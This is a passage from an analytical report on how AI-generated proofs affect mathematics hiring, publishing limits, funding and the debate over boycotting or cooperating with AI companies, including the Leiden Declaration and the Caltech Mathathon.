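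These good outcomes are not guaranteed. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes has been lucky. Committees then learn nothing from a pass, so they hire nobody unless they value papers enough to hire on papers alone. An applicant who did study deeply would look like the lucky ones and gain nothing from the effort. Pal and Park conclude that departments must commit together, in advance, to rewarding understanding. A better test achieves nothing if committees still hire applicants who fail it but have many papers.

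Pal and Park also recommend that committees adopt a rule against hiring on number of papers alone, and do so before anyone applies with an extraordinary number. In their simulations, committees that no longer met such applicants sometimes drifted into a policy of accepting them, since a policy that was never used did them no harm. Once committees had that policy, the strongest applicants gave up deep study.

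In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, asks committees to change their job advertisements this year, without waiting for departments to agree, to name the activities they think will remain valuable. Harlev expects consensus to emerge from what the committees try. Harlev had used AI to prove a significant result in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an adviser looking for the clearest version of the argument, and began to worry partway through that someone else would publish first.

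The model supports Harlev more than Pal and Park's conclusion suggests. Most people applying for jobs this winter learned their mathematics before AI could write research papers, so a department that starts testing for understanding should still find plenty of applicants who have it, even if no other department does the same. The trap would take hold later, if students stopped pursuing understanding because they saw that it didn't help anyone get a job. Departments therefore have a good reason to act early, even if they eventually need to coordinate.

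The model also assumes that people learn nothing about their field while using AI to do research, a simplification that Pal and Park acknowledge. If some people do learn this way, there is less of a trade-off between producing papers and understanding the field.

### Limits on papers, and what anyone has adopted

The clearest changes so far are in publishing. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while the site improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

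The limit of two papers a month mainly affects people who mass-produce papers, because most pure mathematicians would never write that many. It should stop one person posting several short AI-written papers a day. But it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

In July, arXiv also clarified that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit papers containing unchecked AI output, according to CERN Courier (2026). The site requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. The rule punishes carelessness, but a correct paper with real references could pass even if its author doesn't understand it.

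Harlev reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR and the journal TMLR have introduced submission quotas. TMLR has also given more weight to clear writing when deciding which papers to accept. Neither is a mathematics publication, though both receive theoretical papers.

Some mathematicians want to change what people publish as well as how much. Morris (2026), in *Let's stop writing papers…*, suggests moving away from journal papers towards more varied mathematical output. Participants in the October summit proposed repositories for AI-generated results, websites for collaborative projects and places to publish good explanations. A mathematics department might learn to judge such work, but promotion cases usually also go to people outside the department. A chemist or historian on a university committee knows roughly what a paper in a good journal means, but may not know how to judge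 a website.

Mathematics departments show much less sign of adopting the proposals. Florida State University's *AI and mathematical research* lists a talk on the September summit's report by Gigliola Staffilani of MIT, who took part in the summit, so the university is at least discussing the subject. But no mathematics department appears to have announced new hiring criteria or doctoral rules based on either summit, and no funder appears to have changed its grants in response.

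Timing partly explains this. When the October report appeared, many American departments would already have been advertising jobs for next year. They could still change their interviews this winter, but new advertisements will mostly have to wait until autumn 2027. Guidelines for doctoral students are easier to write. On 19 October, a group of symplectic geometers published Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), conceding that the advice might soon be obsolete.

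### Who would pay for the posts?

These reforms could change which mathematicians are hired without changing the number of jobs. The hypothetical department that shrank from thirty professors to twenty could adopt all of them and still leave ten posts empty. Another respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues wrote that mathematicians may not decide the future of their discipline, because "accountants, administrators, boards of directors" control its funding and office space.

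The reforms could still help indirectly, because universities are more likely to keep letting mathematicians judge one another if new hires clearly know their subject. But a university with a large deficit may cut even a department it trusts.

Some proposals address people outside mathematics. One of the October summit's ten main recommendations is that universities and funding agencies prioritise training and funding for students and early-career mathematicians. This comes closest to addressing Olson's fear, since postdocs would probably be among the first to lose their jobs. But it doesn't specify an amount of funding, and the ten include no recommendation that universities protect professors' research time.

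*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* also proposes that research teams write a plan stating which parts of their work will use AI and how they will continue to understand and direct it. If funders required such plans, applicants could budget for the months needed to understand a result. However, a model could write a convincing plan, so a funder would have to question the team afterwards to learn whether they had followed it.

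The National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026), also aimed at university leaders, summarises a workshop on how universities judge researchers in all subjects. It criticises universities' heavy reliance on grants and publication metrics. If universities changed these measures, mathematicians would find it easier to get credit for explaining a proof, but the workshop was not about how many researchers to employ.

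Guillen (2026), in *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics*, complains that mathematicians have talked a lot about their feelings and fears but too little about their material interests. He wants to reform the "social contract" between mathematics and the public by replacing quotas for papers and theorems with more understanding, collaboration with other sciences and public engagement. Supporters of the Leiden Declaration worry that technology companies will choose problems that show off their models. According to Scientific American, independent funding could help mathematicians keep a say in how their field develops. Both arguments give governments a reason to fund mathematics, but they give a dean little reason to fill a particular post.

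Brune and van Erven (2026) have drafted a plan for mathematicians across the Netherlands, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*. They argue that people must remain responsible for understanding results and judging their value, partly because this keeps mathematics useful to other disciplines and to society. The draft is dated 27 November, and they scheduled a workshop for 4 December to discuss it, so it is too early for the plan to have affected any budget.

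Companies might pay for some posts, and the October participants favour partnerships with them. An unpaid group of nine mathematicians already advises OpenAI and other companies on releasing results, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). The group's advice may make proofs easier to understand, but the group does not employ anyone to study them. *Hostages* (2026) proposes that departments install their own language models to stay independent of commercial ones, which would add to their costs.

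Etingof and Gerovitch think many posts will survive without a new agreement. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematics positions, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect institutional inertia to preserve teaching jobs for the foreseeable future. These are reasonable grounds for confidence at MIT, where they work. A public university with few endowed chairs can rely only on inertia, which protects teaching better than research time.

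Since most mathematicians' salaries depend on teaching, changes to undergraduate courses may save more posts than any of the new hiring criteria. Leaders in the mathematical and statistical sciences met in May to discuss such changes, and TPSE Math's *A Vision for Modernizing Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes their shared conviction that the courses must adapt to AI, abundant data and powerful computing tools. If engineering departments still wanted the courses, deans would have a reason to keep paying the people who teach them. The two Harvard summits did not cover undergraduate teaching, though the October report mentions it as a possible subject for a future summit.

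## Should mathematicians refuse AI or work with the companies that build it?

Mathematicians who fear for their funding disagree about whether to work with AI companies. Some want to withhold all help from firms they believe are taking over the subject. Others would accept the companies' tools and money, and hope to influence what the companies release and how. The Leiden Declaration allows both approaches, because its signatories may use AI or avoid it.

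### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 people from ten countries discussed the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group of sixteen, including Bryna Kra and Michael Harris, then spent eight months drafting it. They published it on 2 June, and 4,445 people had signed it by late November. Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner that the drafters' relations to AI were "extremely varied", which may be why they ask for few drastic measures.

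The drafters ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, look for the earlier work behind an AI's answer and never credit an AI system as an author. They also ask mathematicians to consider whether to use a tool at all, even if doing without it delays a result. They want professional organisations and charitable funders to insist on peer-reviewed publication, support research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and provide legal help to mathematicians negotiating with companies. The drafters want governments to regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of trusting press releases. They ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another and let their employees speak openly about company policy.

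None of this is binding, and the drafters admit that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. Four months after the drafters asked mathematicians to insist on peer review, OpenAI published its October results on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, as did Jeremy Avigad's institute, which called the recommendations "intentionally modest". The executive committee of the European Mathematical Society was more guarded, saying in a statement that its members had disagreed and that AI's role in mathematics was changing rapidly.

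The warning about jobs is more about who gets support than how much support there is. The drafters say the use of AI may become "incentivized for its own sake", which would distort hiring, funding and recognition. Committees might favour applicants who use AI, and problems that AI can solve. Mathematicians who lack access to the best models, or who refuse on principle to use them, would lose out. The drafters add that tight university budgets give researchers more reason to accept a company's terms, however one-sided.

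Much of this would be true even if no university cut any posts. The declaration's concerns are closer to Litt's worry about incentives than to Olson's about budgets. If mathematicians followed it, a hiring committee would know more about how each applicant had worked, and a dean might have more confidence in the committee's choice. But the drafters do not ask universities to protect posts or research time, so a dean who already wanted a smaller department would find little in the text to disagree with.

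The declaration could affect budgets more by changing what the public believes about mathematics. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Harris writes that both optimists and pessimists worry that company publicity, which the media often repeat uncritically, gives a distorted image of what mathematics is for. A minister who thinks mathematicians exist to settle conjectures will conclude that they no longer need funding when a company settles several hundred at once. This is a good reason for mathematicians to talk to journalists, as the drafters ask, though few are paid for the time it takes.

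### The case for refusing

Max Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He wants departments to adopt anti-AI policies for students' work, to value AI-free papers more highly when awarding tenure, and to reserve some job openings for mathematicians who avoid AI.

Reserved posts are important to this plan because, in the job market that Litt describes, an applicant who avoids AI writes fewer papers than one who uses it, and loses the job. If refusal were only a personal pledge, the people who took it would gradually disappear from the profession. Reserved posts remove this penalty for avoiding AI, which the Leiden drafters identified as one of the dangers.

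Other opponents have formed the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its existence on 12 September, four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. It aims to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies" and has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. According to its *Members* page, everyone who joins promises not to give AI companies labour, knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical text that a model wrote. Members can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members do not use AI models in their research.

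The association had 808 members in early October. By 21 October it had 1,008, of whom 654 belonged to the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). So about a third had not promised to keep AI out of their own research. They object to the companies, or to machine-written papers, more than to AI itself, and at least some of them would think Weinreich's total opposition goes too far.

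The association responded to OpenAI's October release within a day. In one of its *Statements* (2026), it called the publication of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It said mathematicians had not asked for the work and urged them to stop working with OpenAI.

AI companies get valuable things from mathematicians, including expert advice, libraries of formal proofs to train on and the prestige of a difficult subject. The Leiden drafters explain that formal proofs give a company almost unlimited feedback for training a model. The company can then present the model's theorems as evidence of general intelligence. If well-known mathematicians declined to advise, comment or appear at launches, each announcement would be worth less to the company.

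Refusing AI also gives an answer to Weinreich's question of why anyone should pay a human to prompt a computer. A university that hires a mathematician who works without AI is at least paying for something an AI subscription would not provide. Such posts would also help keep some mathematical expertise independent of AI companies.

But a boycott would have most effect on the work of explaining results, because companies still need people for that. A model can find a proof without a mathematician's help. If no expert will then discuss it with the company, the proof may go unexplained for longer, which is the outcome the association says it fears. The association complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof. It also said that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that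 it was correct, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The complaint about understanding still stands, and only people willing to study the proof can resolve it.

### Can a discipline do without AI's results?

In a reply to Weinreich on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak argues that mathematics without AI has no viable future as an academic field. He says many of the greatest mathematicians, from Archimedes to von Neumann, cared about applications, and people who care about applications can't ignore a discovery just because AI helped make it. He thinks Weinreich's view better suits mathematics as an art. But he doubts that rejecting AI completely is wise even for mathematics as a hobby or a sport, since chess players use computers and chess is thriving.

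He also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that used AI. The question became much harder in November. Number theorists have written many papers whose theorems begin "Assume the Riemann hypothesis". Authors willing to cite the AI proof can now delete that phrase, while those who refuse must keep assuming something that everyone knows to be true. Each new paper that builds on the proof also adds to the results they can't use. If AI-free papers may cite such results, the rule is much easier to follow, but their authors still depend on AI.

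Refusal has another drawback if Scott Aaronson is right that people who understand the new mathematics will find uses for it. Mathematicians who turn away from AI's results would leave those uses, and a good argument for funding, to others. This is a serious problem for anyone who won't read an AI's proof. It is less serious for members of the association, who could refuse to work for OpenAI and still spend their careers studying what its models proved. Neither of their two commitments forbids them to read such a proof, work out why it is true and publish an explanation in their own words.

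Departments would also struggle to enforce Weinreich's proposal, since even an oral examination can't establish who did the research. If a reserved post were the easiest way to get a permanent job, some applicants would say they had avoided AI when they hadn't. The association relies on public pledges, so colleagues can at least hold people to what they promised.

Universities would respond to refusal in different ways. A small college that promotes close contact with teachers might advertise mathematicians who work without AI, and a few donors might endow a chair for one. A large public university depends more on service teaching, and if its mathematicians kept AI out of calculus courses, the engineering department might decide to teach calculus itself. Reserving posts for mathematicians who avoid AI also wouldn't increase the number of posts. In the hypothetical department that lost ten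 of its thirty professors, the dean could have reserved five of the remaining posts for them and still saved the same amount.

### What the companies offer

People who favour cooperation argue that AI companies will produce proofs whether or not mathematicians work with them. Mathematicians who talk to a company might persuade it to publish proofs in a more useful form or to pay for some of the work that follows, and they would give up that chance by refusing.

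OpenAI has changed its practice since the summer, at least partly because mathematicians complained. Howlett reported such complaints about the ten results of August in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. By 21 September the company's newest model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The speed surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians and led to discussions about how to prepare the field, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood.

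After the October release, OpenAI tried a different approach with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October. It announced three discoveries, including one that implies the Kakeya conjecture and another that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. The company described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the results, and the experts recommended a different way of releasing each one.

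A company recently praised for solving hundreds of problems was now saying that its proofs did not amount to scientific understanding until other people had worked on them. Mathematicians could quote that statement when asking a dean for support. But the people doing this work will mostly be professors paid by their universities, so the arrangement also resembles Collas's externality.

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians respond to AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the $15 million combines money and resources, and that OpenAI is contributing $5 million of it. The announcements do not specify how much the foundation and Anthropic will each contribute. Mathematicians will submit proposals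 for workshops, conferences and other activities, and the foundation will oversee the awards, which should give the companies less influence over who receives them. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as an attempt to deal with mathematicians' anger.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI also promises 100,000 researchers in science, mathematics and engineering free use of its best models. The researchers must work at selected institutions, so the programme could widen the gap in access that the Leiden drafters warned about.

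Critics say OpenAI still discloses too little. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected the day after the October release that the company had not explained its procedure, its model's design or how often it failed. A rough success rate of 9% soon emerged, but much of the rest is still unknown. A month later, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the lack of transparency was still causing problems. This affects mathematicians who want to absorb the results, because a record of what the model tried and abandoned could show them why the successful approach works.

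The Association for Human Mathematics makes a more damaging criticism. It says OpenAI claimed to have drawn on the advisory group's advice but ignored the group's first public recommendation, that AI companies not test advanced problems on internal models. Many of the October results already existed when the group was formed, so OpenAI could not have followed that advice for them. But its models found the main proof behind the Kakeya result on 18 October, after the group had issued the advice. The advisers say they have no power over any company's decisions. So far they seem to have influenced how OpenAI publishes its results much more than which problems it works on.

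### Could company money replace a university's?

The $15 million is about 6% of the annual budget of NSF's mathematics division, and nobody has promised to repeat it. A better comparison may be with the cost of the work OpenAI has created for mathematicians. Suppose a postdoc costs $100,000 a year, including overheads, and needs six months to absorb one result. Each result would then cost $50,000 to absorb, and all 372 in the October release would cost $18.6 million. The joint effort would not cover this even if its $15 million were all cash and none went to conferences. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, so on these assumptions understanding a proof costs at least fifty times as much as finding it.

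Permanent posts are more expensive still. A donor who endows a chair invests a sum and pays the professor from the returns. At a return of 4% a year, OpenAI's $5 million would produce $200,000 a year, roughly enough for one professor. OpenAI is large enough to afford many such gifts, but it has offered a different kind of support, as has the AI for Math Fund, which the trading firm XTX Markets helped to found. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes awards of up to $1 million for 24 months of work on open-source projects. This is generous by the standards of mathematics, but it pays people to build tools and ends after two years, while a professor hired at 35 may stay for three decades.

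Companies can also change their minds quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged $1 million in computing credits to a student competition at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) this year, but neither was still a sponsor when it was due to take place. The students found other backers within weeks, but a department that had hired five postdocs with a company's money might not be able to replace it that quickly.

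Dependence on the models could be harder to escape than dependence on grants. A department that uses a free model for a few years will design courses around it and train students who have never worked without it. If the company starts to charge, the department will probably pay, and may find the money by leaving a post empty. Researchers who rely on a company may also hesitate to criticise it, and may choose problems that its model handles well. The Leiden drafters want public computing partly for this reason, and *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* recommends building infrastructure designed for academics. Such infrastructure would protect mathematicians' independence, but the money for it might come from the same public budgets that pay for postdocs.

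Company money could make a university more willing to pay for mathematicians if it came with conditions. For example, a company might fund a postdoc only if the university promised to keep an existing professorship. Without such a condition, a dean who sees a company paying for workshops and young researchers may decide that the university no longer needs to pay for them. Participants at the October summit at Harvard wanted the mathematics community to guide any partnerships and trainees to be at the centre of them, but a partnership can meet both requirements while the university cuts its own spending.

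### Where the two sides have met

The Oxford mathematicians Ben Green and Jon Keating convened a meeting on mathematics and AI at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 29 October. More than 300 people attended in person and over 750 online. Green told them there was potential for a golden age, but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

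Plus Maths wrote that the mathematicians had met to decide on their response to AI. The Royal Society's summary, published on 16 November, describes the aim more loosely, as discussing the developments and their implications. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, which is unrelated to the British prime minister, lists human understanding, publishing and professional recognition among the topics. The meeting appears to have produced no resolution about academic posts or research time, and the society could not have imposed one on universities.

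On 31 October Tao (2026) drew attention to *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, a report from another British body, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. The academy argues that as AI does more technical work, people will still have to identify promising questions, assess whether results are reliable and turn discoveries into something useful. Its priorities include education, independent verification and access to AI. This approach allows cooperation with AI companies without relying on their goodwill. A university's finance committee might find this case more useful, because it gives a reason to employ mathematicians that doesn't depend on valuing mathematics for its own sake. The argument is most convincing for fields with obvious uses, and would help a specialist in an obscure part of number theory less.

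The clearest agreement between opponents came from the Caltech competition, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described on 22 October. In August a few students planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI for 40 hours to settle open conjectures and build theories. They asked Anthropic for funding, expecting about $50,000, and it offered $1 million. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, then drafted an open letter asking the organizers to suspend the event. Signatories feared that AI companies would take the credit for talented students' work and that the teams would produce a lot of poor mathematics. About 2,000 mathematicians signed, and a similar number of people applied to compete or judge.

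Terence Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, persuaded the two groups to talk. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results instead. As the talks began, OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and soon afterwards Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part. A nonprofit led by Tao and XTX Markets took over the support. Under the new rules, which both sides announced in late September, some teams would spend two months after the contest revising and writing up their work with mentors.

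Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, began collecting proofs that are correct but very hard to read. One, from 1963, is more than 250 pages long and fills an entire issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Mathematicians already know the theorem is true, so a team could succeed only by finding an argument that people can follow more easily. Tao said there had been less disagreement between the two sides than reports suggested, since everybody wanted to move mathematics forward.

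The students agreed to use AI to help people absorb mathematics, which both sides could accept. They did not have to settle whether to work with AI companies, because neither company was involved by the time they announced the new format. The organisers scheduled the contest for mid-November, so the first write-ups would be due in January. If the write-ups are good, mathematics departments will have an example of AI making an old proof easier to teach, which is more useful to a university than another theorem it could have read for free. But a competition can't pay for the university places and salaries that the students and their mentors already have.
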